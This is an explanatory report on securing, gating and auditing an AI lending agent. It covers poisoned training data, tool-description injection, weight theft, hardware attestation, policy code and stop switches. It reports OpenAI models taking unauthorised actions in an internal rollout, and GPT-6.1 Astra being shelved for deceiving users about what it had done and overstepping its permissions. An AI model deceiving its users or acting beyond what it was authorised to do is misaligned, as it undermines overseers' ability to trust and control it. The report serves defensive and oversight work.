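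The design protects the choice of action but does not check whether the data is true. If an applicant forges a payslip that shows €9,000 a month, the second model will return 9,000. For a task as narrow as loan paperwork, the lender could go further and write the steps in ordinary software, using the model only to extract figures. The system would be less flexible with unusual requests, but the lender would have much less to defend.

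### Where the components came from

The lender got most of its system from others. The scoring model came from a supplier, the payslip reader from an open-source project and several tools from other companies. An attacker could have tampered with any of them on the way to the lender.

A signature lets the lender check that the model files it received match the ones the supplier released. The supplier computes a fingerprint of every file in the release, including the settings, and signs the list with a private key. The lender's software recomputes the fingerprints before it loads the model and stops if one differs. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing and checking models in April 2025. The file format also affects security, because some older formats can run code when a program opens them, while newer ones such as safetensors hold only numbers and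 labels.

A valid signature shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but not that the training data was clean. If somebody had planted 250 malicious documents in that data, the supplier would sign the model without knowing it was poisoned.

A component inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists every model, dataset, library and tool in a system with its version and origin. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets as well as code. An inventory does not prevent security problems by itself, but it speeds up the response to them. When a researcher reports a flaw in a library for opening PDFs, the lender can find out in minutes whether the payslip reader uses that library.

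Agents make inventories go out of date faster. OWASP warns that tools an agent connects to at runtime can be poisoned, and cites an attack through GitHub's connector. The model reads each tool's description, so a changed description can change the agent's behaviour even if the lender's code stays the same. The lender can fingerprint each description when it approves the tool and block the tool if the fingerprint changes.

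### Protecting weights and proving what is running

The scoring model's weights may fit in a file of a few megabytes, which an employee could copy to a phone. The usual protections are encryption, a short list of people with access, and an alarm on large transfers. The stakes are much higher for frontier language models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. A mid-sized lender can't reach the top levels and doesn't need to for a credit-scoring model.

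Attackers can sometimes copy a model without access to its file by sending many inputs and fitting their own model to the answers. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends monitoring interactions with a deployed model and regularly assessing it for such extraction and for unauthorised access. Explanations can make copying easier. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that some kinds of explanation reveal a model with far fewer queries than its predictions alone. The lender owes refused applicants their reasons, so it should limit how many trial applications one person can submit rather than withhold the explanation.

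Hardware attestation checks whether the server is still running the approved software, which signatures don't show. The processor contains a private key from its manufacturer. As the system starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the software it loads, which can include the model file. A verifier sends a fresh random number so that a dishonest operator can't replay an old answer, and the processor signs that number together with the fingerprints. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved release.

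The lender could make its agent's identity depend on this check. Kasselman and colleagues list hardware evidence among the signals an identity system can examine before issuing a credential, though they don't require it. If an engineer changed the agent's software without approval, the fingerprints would no longer match, so the agent would get no credential and the authorisation server would issue it no grants.

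Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that protected mode on Nvidia's H100 slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The guarantee is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, an operator could sign false statements about what a server runs. Attestation therefore works best where the lender has reason to trust whoever controls physical access to the server. It also establishes only which software started, and that software may still contain faults.

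### From penetration tests to proofs

In a penetration test, the lender hires specialists to attack its system and report what they find. A reported fault is excellent evidence that the fault exists, but a clean report is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because it shows only that these testers found nothing in two weeks with the access and budget they had. An auditor should ask what the testers were allowed to attack. If they attacked the lender's website but never gave the agent a hostile document, the report doesn't show whether the agent can resist prompt injection.

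Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within set limits. It used to take specialists years, so few companies considered it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

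As Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if the model writing a proof makes things up along the way, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. People do have to read the statement that the proof establishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

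That is still far more than testing can deliver, because an input of only 20 bytes has about 10⁴⁸ possible values and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. If the lender's payslip reader relied on one of these libraries, the proof would be strong evidence that it could resist a whole class of attacks that use malformed files.

The proof would not cover parts of the library that the test programs never call, or differences between the modelled processor and the one in the lender's server. It also would not show that the payslip reader returns the right figure, since a program can confuse gross and net income without crashing. Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model resists prompt injection, partly because nobody can state precisely what the model should do with every possible text. But the lender could aim for a proof about the code that checks grants. That code is short,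 and its central property is easy to state: no payment is made without a valid, unused grant for the same payee and sum.

As AI attackers get stronger, a clean security test result stays reliable for less time. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a hardened company network with no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, broke into that network in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) calls for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes or emerging risks. Once a year now looks too infrequent for a system that can pay out money. A lender could treat the release of a much more capable model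 as an emerging risk and repeat its tests then, even if its own system hasn't changed. A proof, by contrast, holds against any attacker as long as the code stays the same and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

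## Gates on releases and on single actions

A failed security test protects applicants only if it blocks a release or an action. A gate does this by requiring a condition to be met before either can proceed. A release gate holds back a new version of a system until its tests, documents and approvals are in place. A runtime gate checks each action, such as one refund, just before the system takes it. The lender needs both because a version that passed every test can still attempt to pay the wrong person after release.

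### One release, step by step

Suppose the lender wants to correct the instruction that led its agent to enter net income as gross. Instruction template 19 tells the agent to copy the gross figure. Only one sentence has changed, so people will be tempted to release the template without testing it.

The release starts with an entry in a registry, a database of every version the lender has built or bought. The entry lists the vendor's model, template 19, the payslip reader and the connected tools, each with a version number and a fingerprint. It also records who made the change and why. The release software installs only versions marked as approved in the registry. The gate works only if nobody can install a version any other way, such as by copying a template onto the server by hand.

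The software then runs the tests and compares the results with thresholds such as these:

- The agent reads the gross income correctly on at least 980 of 1,000 test payslips.
- It reads at least 95% of scans and 95% of photos correctly, counted separately.
- On every other task, it scores no more than one point below template 18.
- It requests no unauthorised payment in 300 tests with hostile documents.

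Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one ability from hiding a loss in another. The lender also has to set them before it sees any results, and count every attempt. A version that reads 97% of payslips correctly in the long run should fail the first test, but it has about a 3% chance of reading at least 980 correctly in a random sample of 1,000. If the team can draw a fresh sample after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is nearly 30%. An auditor who sees only the successful attempt would have no reason to doubt the result.

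Next, a named person decides whether to release the version. This should be somebody who did not write the change and doesn't have to meet its deadline. The approver signs the fingerprint of the whole release, so nobody can slip in another edit afterwards. If there is a good reason to release a version that missed a threshold, such as closing a security hole, the record should include that reason and a date by which the lender must fix the shortfall.

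Even then, the new version should reach applicants gradually. It can first run in shadow mode, where it processes real cases but its output has no effect, and then handle 1% of cases, then 10%, and finally all of them. The early stages limit harm but reveal little about rare faults. Suppose template 19 causes an error in one case in 200. At 1% of the lender's 1,000 daily cases, it handles 70 cases in a week and has only a 30% chance of producing at least one such error. At 10%, it handles 700 and the chance is 97%, though someone still has to notice the error.

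IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI had to reverse a limited, monitored internal rollout of a model that could work on open-ended tasks for long periods, because the model took actions its users had not authorised. OpenAI halted access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's alignment over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then redeployed the model with restrictions. A lender would also do well to turn incidents into tests, for example by including the payslip with two income figures in every future test set.

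The last part of the pipeline is rollback, which means returning to the previous version. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change on 9 July 2025. The change went to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some live services. Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search had far more errors for about 35 minutes. OpenAI restored normal service by rolling the change back. A lender that applies lighter checks to minor components could have a similar failure if its list of what depends on them is wrong.

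Rollback is possible only while the old version still exists, so the lender can't return to a model that its vendor has retired. Rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, so the lender would have to search its log for every case that template 19 handled, correct the applications and recover any wrong payments.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead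 with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An average over all tests might have hidden that behaviour. A more persistent agent would be a poor upgrade for a lender if it sometimes claimed to have asked an applicant for a payslip when it hadn't.

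Outsiders could verify that the model did not appear in ChatGPT in October and that a named official had given a reason on the record. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI's phrase, but outsiders can't tell from it where the bar was, when OpenAI set it or how far the model fell short. The public also couldn't test the model, because OpenAI never released it. Multiple news reports add little corroboration because they rely on the same few sources. For example, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays the Journal's story.

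It's also unclear how much the decision restricted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, deployment inside the company, and deployment to the public. Cancelling the public release doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model.

Some of OpenAI's other thresholds are easier to check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that an earlier Astra model reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction. An outside body with access to the model can test that description, as the AI Security Institute did with its simulated company network. OpenAI (2026) also describes a published governance document, tied to Californian and European requirements, that covers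 areas including risk assessment, security and incident response. Outsiders can use such a document to check whether a company follows its stated process, but they still need the results for a particular model.

A completed release usually leaves more public evidence than a cancelled one. When GPT-6.2 followed in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included a safety overview, capability assessments and a change log, and users could try the model. For the shelved model, the public got only a few sentences from an official. I still count those sentences as evidence that the gate can stop a release, because cancelling a flagship model a few weeks before launch is expensive, but they don't show how often the gate lets through a model that it should stop.

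A company can make a stopped release easier to verify without publishing its tests. Before testing, it could give an outside auditor the fingerprint of a file containing the thresholds. Afterwards, it would show the auditor the file and the scores. If the fingerprint matched, the auditor would know that nobody had changed the thresholds after seeing the results. The lender could do this for template 19 at almost no cost.

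### Checking each refund

A runtime gate consists of a policy decision point and an enforcement point, which requests decisions from the decision point and carries them out. In the system Shaw tested, the enforcement point is a library wrapped around each tool, so every call to the tool first goes to the decision point. A gateway in front of the tools, or a proxy that inspects the agent's network traffic, can also serve as the enforcement point. For refunds, the payment system should also check the grant, in case a call bypasses the library.

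Commercial versions of most such mechanisms exist. Ansari counts 15 of 20 with technology already in production, though with very uneven assurance.

Engineers often write the rules as code, which they can test and version like any other software. Two common tools for this are Open Policy Agent, whose language is called Rego, and Amazon's Cedar. In Rego, the lender's rule for refunds could look like this:

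```
package refunds

default answer := "deny"

file := data.cases[input.case]

valid if {
    input.payee == file.account
    input.amount > 0
    input.amount + file.refunded <= file.fees_paid
}

answer := "allow" if {
    valid
    input.amount <= 50
    input.amount + data.unasked_today <= 1000
}

answer := "ask" if {
    valid
    input.amount > 50
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

Here `input` is the agent's request, and `data` holds the lender's own records. A refund is valid if it goes to the account on file and the total refunded doesn't exceed the fees paid. The gate automatically allows valid refunds of up to €50, to a total of €1,000 a day. It sends those between €50 and €500 to a person and denies everything else. If the applicant in case 20790 has paid €450 in fees, a request to refund €450 returns "ask". Once the lender has paid that refund, a second request for €450 returns "deny"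 because it would bring the total refunded to €900.

Code runs exactly as written, which can produce unintended results. If a case has no value for `refunded`, the comparison has no result and the default, "deny", applies. That protects the money, but it would block every applicant's first refund unless the lender stores a zero. The rule can also fail if two requests for €450 arrive together, because the gate would check each against a refunded total of zero and a busy officer might approve both. To prevent this, the gate has to reserve the amount when it returns its decision, or the payment system has to check the total again when it pays.

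Shaw's decision point evaluates every policy twice, in Open Policy Agent and in a separate Python program, and returns an error if the results differ on any rule. This can catch a fault in one of the programs, but not a mistyped limit of €5,000, since both programs would apply it. The lender should therefore keep a list of test requests with known answers, and send each new version of the rules through its release gate.

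New rules can also run in an observing mode, where the decision point records what it would have denied but lets the action proceed. After a week, the lender can see how many refunds a rule would have blocked. Auditors have to read these records carefully because, in Shaw's system, they contain both the decision "deny" and an effective decision of "allow", which means the action ran.

Tallam argues that allow and deny are not enough for agents, and proposes six further responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Escalating to a person corresponds to "ask" in the refund rule. The gate could also defer a refund until the payment system confirms what happened to an earlier one. Modifying a request is riskier, because if the gate cut a refund from €450 to €400, the agent might already have promised the applicant €450. Tallam describes existing policy engines as limited to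 yes or no. This is true of Cedar, but Rego can return other values, as it does in the refund rule. Tallam also wants the gate to review the agent's whole plan before any of it runs, as well as individual requests.

### Rate limits and stop switches

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period, for example 20 refunds an hour. It is useful because nobody has to predict what might go wrong, so it would stop both an agent stuck in a loop and an agent under an attacker's control once they hit the limit. It only works while its counter is available. In Shaw's system, if the store that holds the counters fails, the decision point treats them as zero for every role except those that enforce the rules and fail closed, so the other roles have no rate limit during the outage. The record does mark the rule as "not evaluated" rather than as passed.

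A stop switch halts an agent or a tool altogether. Shaw's decision point checks for one before every action, so an operator can stop all refunds without shutting down the rest of the agent.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a much larger switch that covers all the models running in the company's research systems. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if the switch itself goes down. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reasons to review its procedures, including an alert that had not led to the expected stop.

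The lender's agent takes about 20,000 actions in an eight-hour day, so it would take roughly 24 more in 35 seconds. That delay is acceptable if the actions are mostly reading and writing files. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene. If nobody sees a night-time alert for an hour, the speed of the switch hardly matters. The lender should time a full drill, from the planted fault to the agent's last action, and give someone on every shift the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager.

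Restarting also needs a plan. In another incident, OpenAI found that a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service, causing about 30 minutes of disruption. A lender that pauses refunds for a day could have the same problem. It should run every waiting refund through the gate again before paying, because an officer may have paid some by hand during the pause.

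### When the gate itself fails

If the decision point returns no answer, the enforcement point has to either refuse the action (fail-closed) or let it run (fail-open). Shaw's system lets an organisation choose a default, which individual roles can make stricter but never looser. The lender could choose by comparing the harm of an unchecked action with the harm of a delay.

| Action | If the gate gives no answer | Reason |
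|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Refuse | A wrong payment is hard to recover, and the applicant can usually wait an hour |
| Email a document to an outside address | Refuse | Nobody can take back a bank statement |
| Read the lender's income guide | Run and record the gap | The action changes nothing |
| Send a letter that is due today | Hand over to an officer | An unchecked letter and a late one can both do harm |

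Tallam prefers every gate to fail closed, in line with the security principle of fail-safe defaults. That is right for payments, but if a short outage stops all work, staff will soon look for a way to turn the gates off.

Overload can have the same effect as an outage. Each copy of Shaw's decision point accepts up to 64 requests at once and returns an error to any others, without recording anything. In fail-open mode, the extra actions run unchecked. Checks are especially important when an agent suddenly sends hundreds of requests, because it is probably malfunctioning. The fail-closed setting for payments avoids this problem.

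### The arithmetic of screening

Written rules can't catch every harmful action. For example, a letter that gives an applicant the wrong deadline may satisfy every rule. The lender could add a screening gate, often another model, that flags suspicious actions and holds them for a person to review.

Suppose the lender grows until its agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The screen detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags

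0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 99,900 = 95 + 999 = 1,094 actions

and misses five harmful ones. Fewer than one flagged action in eleven is harmful, although the error rates look low, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one. At two minutes each, reviewing the flagged actions takes about 36 hours a day, or six people who each review for six hours.

The lender can shorten the queue by making the screen less sensitive or by screening fewer actions. In the last row below, it screens only the 10,000 actions that move money or send data outside, which I assume include 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

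| Set-up | Flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions, 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 1,094 | 95 | 5 | 36 hours |
| All actions, 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 180 | 80 | 20 | 6 hours |
| Riskiest 10,000 actions, 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 185 | 86 | 14 | 6 hours |

Both changes save about 30 hours of work a day but let more harmful actions through. The last option is probably the best use of six hours, because the harmful actions it leaves unscreened don't involve payments or leaks.

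These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful actions in the first queue, they stop 76 and approve 19. The screen missed another five, so 24 harmful actions get through in total.

### What a human approval is worth

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It would cover the lender's scoring model from December 2027, but perhaps not an agent that only collects documents and pays refunds.

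The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), participants performed a monitoring task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse overall. They missed events when the aid failed to point them out, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists less accurate, although accuracy fell most among the least experienced.

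Both kinds of error could occur at the lender. An officer may approve a refund because the agent's summary looks reasonable, without opening the fee record. Officers may also stop looking for problems in actions that the screen hasn't flagged.

Workload makes this worse. If the lender has only two reviewers for the 1,094 flagged actions and each works six hours, they have about 40 seconds per action, the same time the officer took to confirm the mistaken loan refusal.

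Coding agents have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because many ask the user's permission before editing a file or running a command. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) warns that constant requests can lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of reviewer fatigue. A perfect reviewer of the lender's first queue would approve the 999 harmless actions, or 91% of the queue, while a reviewer who read nothing would approve 100%. If the agent asked about every action, even the perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To interpret the rate, the lender has to compare it with the share of requests that should be approved, which it usually doesn't know.

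One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic gave its coding agent a sandbox, a closed area in which it can work freely, so it needs permission mainly to reach something outside. The refund rule similarly allows small refunds to the account on file without approval. A second remedy is to let software review the remaining low-risk actions. Fixed rules are safest for this, because prompt injection can't influence them.

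When a request still goes to a person, the screen should make the decision easier to check. For a refund, it could first show the fee record and earlier refunds, then require the officer to enter the amount owed before it shows the agent's figure. An officer who enters €0 when the agent has requested €450 will notice the conflict. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it is practical only if the lender has already cut the number of requests.

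The lender should also measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It can plant requests with known errors among the real ones, block any payment on them, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 80 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Staff should know about the tests, but not which cases are planted. Planted errors must be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. At two a day, the lender would need 50 working days to collect 100 results.

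## Auditing a claim about a deployed system

The lender can plant errors to estimate how many mistakes its reviewers catch, but a regulator or an applicant has to trust the lender's report of the result. An audit lets someone else check. The auditor first specifies the claim, the criteria for judging it, and the actions and period it covers, then gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. An auditor who reads the records before setting the criteria may drift towards criteria that the records happen to meet.

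### Kinds of audit

In an internal audit, the lender's audit staff check the system. They know it well and can easily come back with more questions, but they work for the company whose claims they are judging. In a customer audit, the lender examines the company that sold it the scoring model, usually because their contract gives it the right to. A small customer may struggle to negotiate that right. In an independent audit, an outside body with no stake in the result does the checking, mainly for people who can't do it themselves.

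Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, examines how an organisation runs its AI work, such as whether somebody is responsible for each risk and whether staff follow the release procedure. A product test examines the system itself, for instance by giving the agent 1,000 payslips and counting the errors.

A lender can pass a management audit and fail a product test, or the reverse. A lender whose agent enters net income as gross could still pass the management audit if it has a working procedure for finding and correcting such errors. A lender with an accurate agent could pass the product test in June and then release an untested template in July. So a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence that its scoring model is accurate.

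### Making a claim checkable

"Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The idea comes from professional assurance, where practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available before they accept a job.

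Suppose the lender tells its customers that a person approves every refund. That is false as it stands, since the lender's own rule lets the agent pay valid refunds of up to €50 without asking. A checkable version might look like this:

| Element | The lender's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund rule, version 6: a signed-in officer must approve each refund over €50 in advance, through a grant that names the payee and the sum |
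| Actions and period | Every refund over €50 that the agent paid from 1 to 31 March 2028 |
| Records and writers | Payments (the payment processor), grants (the authorisation server), requests (the agent's software) |
| Decision rule | One refund without a grant contradicts the claim; support requires a matching grant for every refund |

Zhao allows three verdicts. A claim that every action met a policy is contradicted if the records establish that one action broke it. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Without this third verdict, an auditor with incomplete evidence would have to report either a pass or a violation.

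The method builds on *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, an auditor judging a single action has to recover the action and its context, check the action against a stated policy, identify who or what was responsible, and know how well the record is protected. A claim about a whole month also needs evidence that no action is missing.

### One claim in five states of evidence

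Zhao's full worked case is about the agent mentioned earlier that emails documents. The firm that runs it states that "a person approves every external email". The records are invented, so the case shows how to reason about evidence but not how often real agents break such rules.

The auditable version of the claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each email must be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before the email was sent. One grant can cover a batch of documents for one recipient. The agent writes one log, the authorisation server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

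| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | The claim is undecidable |
| B | One email on which all three logs agree | This email complied |
| C | One email with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant in a complete server log | The claim is contradicted |
| D | One email with no grant reference, sent in an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
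| E | A valid signed log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A, the settings show what the agent could do, but they don't record any emails. State B is strong evidence about one email, because the server logged its approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and fingerprint. To support the claim, the auditor would need a match like this for every delivery in March.

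The emails in states C and D both lack a grant, but the findings differ. In state C the server's log is complete, so a missing grant means nobody approved one. In state D the firm lost an hour of the log when it moved its storage, and that hour may have included a valid grant. The auditor therefore shouldn't call this a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate failure. Even in state C, the auditor can't conclude that the user didn't want the email sent, only that no approval of the required kind existed.

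State E is the hardest to interpret. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same email account. The auditor could tell these cases apart if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

### Why a signed log can't support the claim

Hash chains and signatures protect the entries in a log, but they can't reveal that an entry was omitted. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with grants. In the second, it also sends a third email without a grant and doesn't log it. The log, its signatures and any checkpoints held by outsiders are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only this log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the verdict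 must be "undecidable".

This is a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary business records. When a company buys something, the supplier keeps its own invoice, but an agent's action may leave no trace outside the agent's log. Zhao therefore adds three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. Evidence, such as a log that the agent's operator doesn't write, must rule out unrecorded violations. Approvals must cover the details that matter, such as the recipient or the sum. And the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity. The earlier experiment, in which a tool's own hash chain missed all 28 planted falsehoods, illustrates the last condition.

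The proof assumes that independent records are accurate and that the audited team can't alter them. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the authorisation server and the gateway, so a senior manager in charge of all three might be able to change all the records. This risk is lower for the lender's refunds because the payment processor is a separate company. The proof also assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents any, yet half of the planted falsehoods in that experiment were additions.

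*Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on Zhao's result and requires certain decision records to state what they do not establish. This would be good practice for audit reports too. For instance, a report on the lender's refunds could state that it doesn't show whether the officers understood what they approved.

Claims based on test scores need similar care. Zhao examined a tool that scores methods for spotting agents with more permissions than their tasks need, using 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every agent scored nearly as high, at 0.601. The rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source, and on two of the six they did slightly worse than flagging everything. An auditor should ask for results by source and for the score of the simplest method.

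### How much a sample proves

Zhao leaves sampling aside, but people can't read every action of a busy agent. At 20,000 actions a day, the lender's agent reaches a million in 50 days. Suppose an auditor draws 300 of them at random and finds no violations. If 1% of all actions were violations, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. More generally, the 95% upper bound after n clean cases is the violation rate p at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

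(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. A million actions could therefore still include about 10,000 violations.

| Random cases, no violations | 95% upper bound | Violations this allows in a million actions | Review time at ten minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 49,000 | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 | 500 hours |
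| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 | 5,000 hours |

A sample can contradict a claim about every action but can't support one. If 100 of a million actions were violations, a sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including any of them. The auditor could support a weaker claim, such as that at least 99% of actions complied.

For some claims, the lender can avoid sampling. Within minutes, a program can match every payment in the processor's records to a grant. The auditor can then use the sample only for questions that need judgement, such as whether the lender really owed the applicant the fee.

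The formula also depends on how the auditor draws and reads the sample. If the auditor draws it from the agent's own log, an unlogged refund cannot be selected, so the processor's record is a better source. Picking 15 cases and checking all 20 actions in each also gives 300 actions. But if an error tends to affect a whole case, the auditor has made only 15 draws, and the bound rises to about 18%. An auditor who recognises only 80% of violations has to raise the 1% bound to about 1.25%.

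Auditors may also want to check the actions where they expect trouble, such as the largest refunds or those paid at night. This usually finds more violations per hour than a random sample, but it can't be used to estimate the violation rate among the actions they didn't select. The lender's auditor would do well to take both kinds of sample and report the results separately.

### What each level of access reveals

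An auditor can only find what the available access allows.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit test applications and compare the results | What happened to real applicants |
| Logs | Check real decisions, and match payments to grants | Events that nobody recorded |
| Weights and code | Rerun old cases, search for weaknesses and study the model's internal workings | Why the company built the model this way |
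| Staff and internal documents | Ask about failed tests, overruled warnings and changed thresholds | What people hide or have forgotten |

Outputs alone can be enough to find discrimination. The auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in age to the scoring model and compare the scores. But a company that recognises the test applications can treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Logs of real decisions make it harder for a company to deceive the auditor this way.

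Access to the weights lets the auditor search much more efficiently. A hidden trigger in the training data might never appear in 10,000 test applications, but someone who can inspect and modify the model has more ways to look for it. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that such access allows stronger attacks and closer study of the model. It also argues that documents about how a company built and deployed the model help auditors design better-targeted tests.

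Staff can explain things that aren't recorded in any file. If the lender lowered its payslip threshold from 980 to 960 the day before release, the registry shows the change, but the auditor has to ask the team why they made it. Engineers may answer more freely when their manager isn't in the room.

Giving an auditor more access also increases the risk that the auditor will leak the model's weights or the applicants' financial information in the full logs. The lender can reduce both risks by having the auditor work on its premises, although this also gives the lender some control over what the auditor sees.

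### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems, and it shows how an audit requirement can go wrong. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify job applicants.

For each group, the audit reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other discrimination laws still apply.

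For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but this doesn't establish that those employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so a missing audit may mean a violation or no duty at all, which made most of these cases undecidable in Zhao's terms.

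Published results are also hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8, and suggest that employers' discretion may explain this. An employer with a poor result has good reason to keep it private, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for failing to comply, which the researchers calculated to be at most $547,500 a year.

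For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits but only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so earlier results disappeared.

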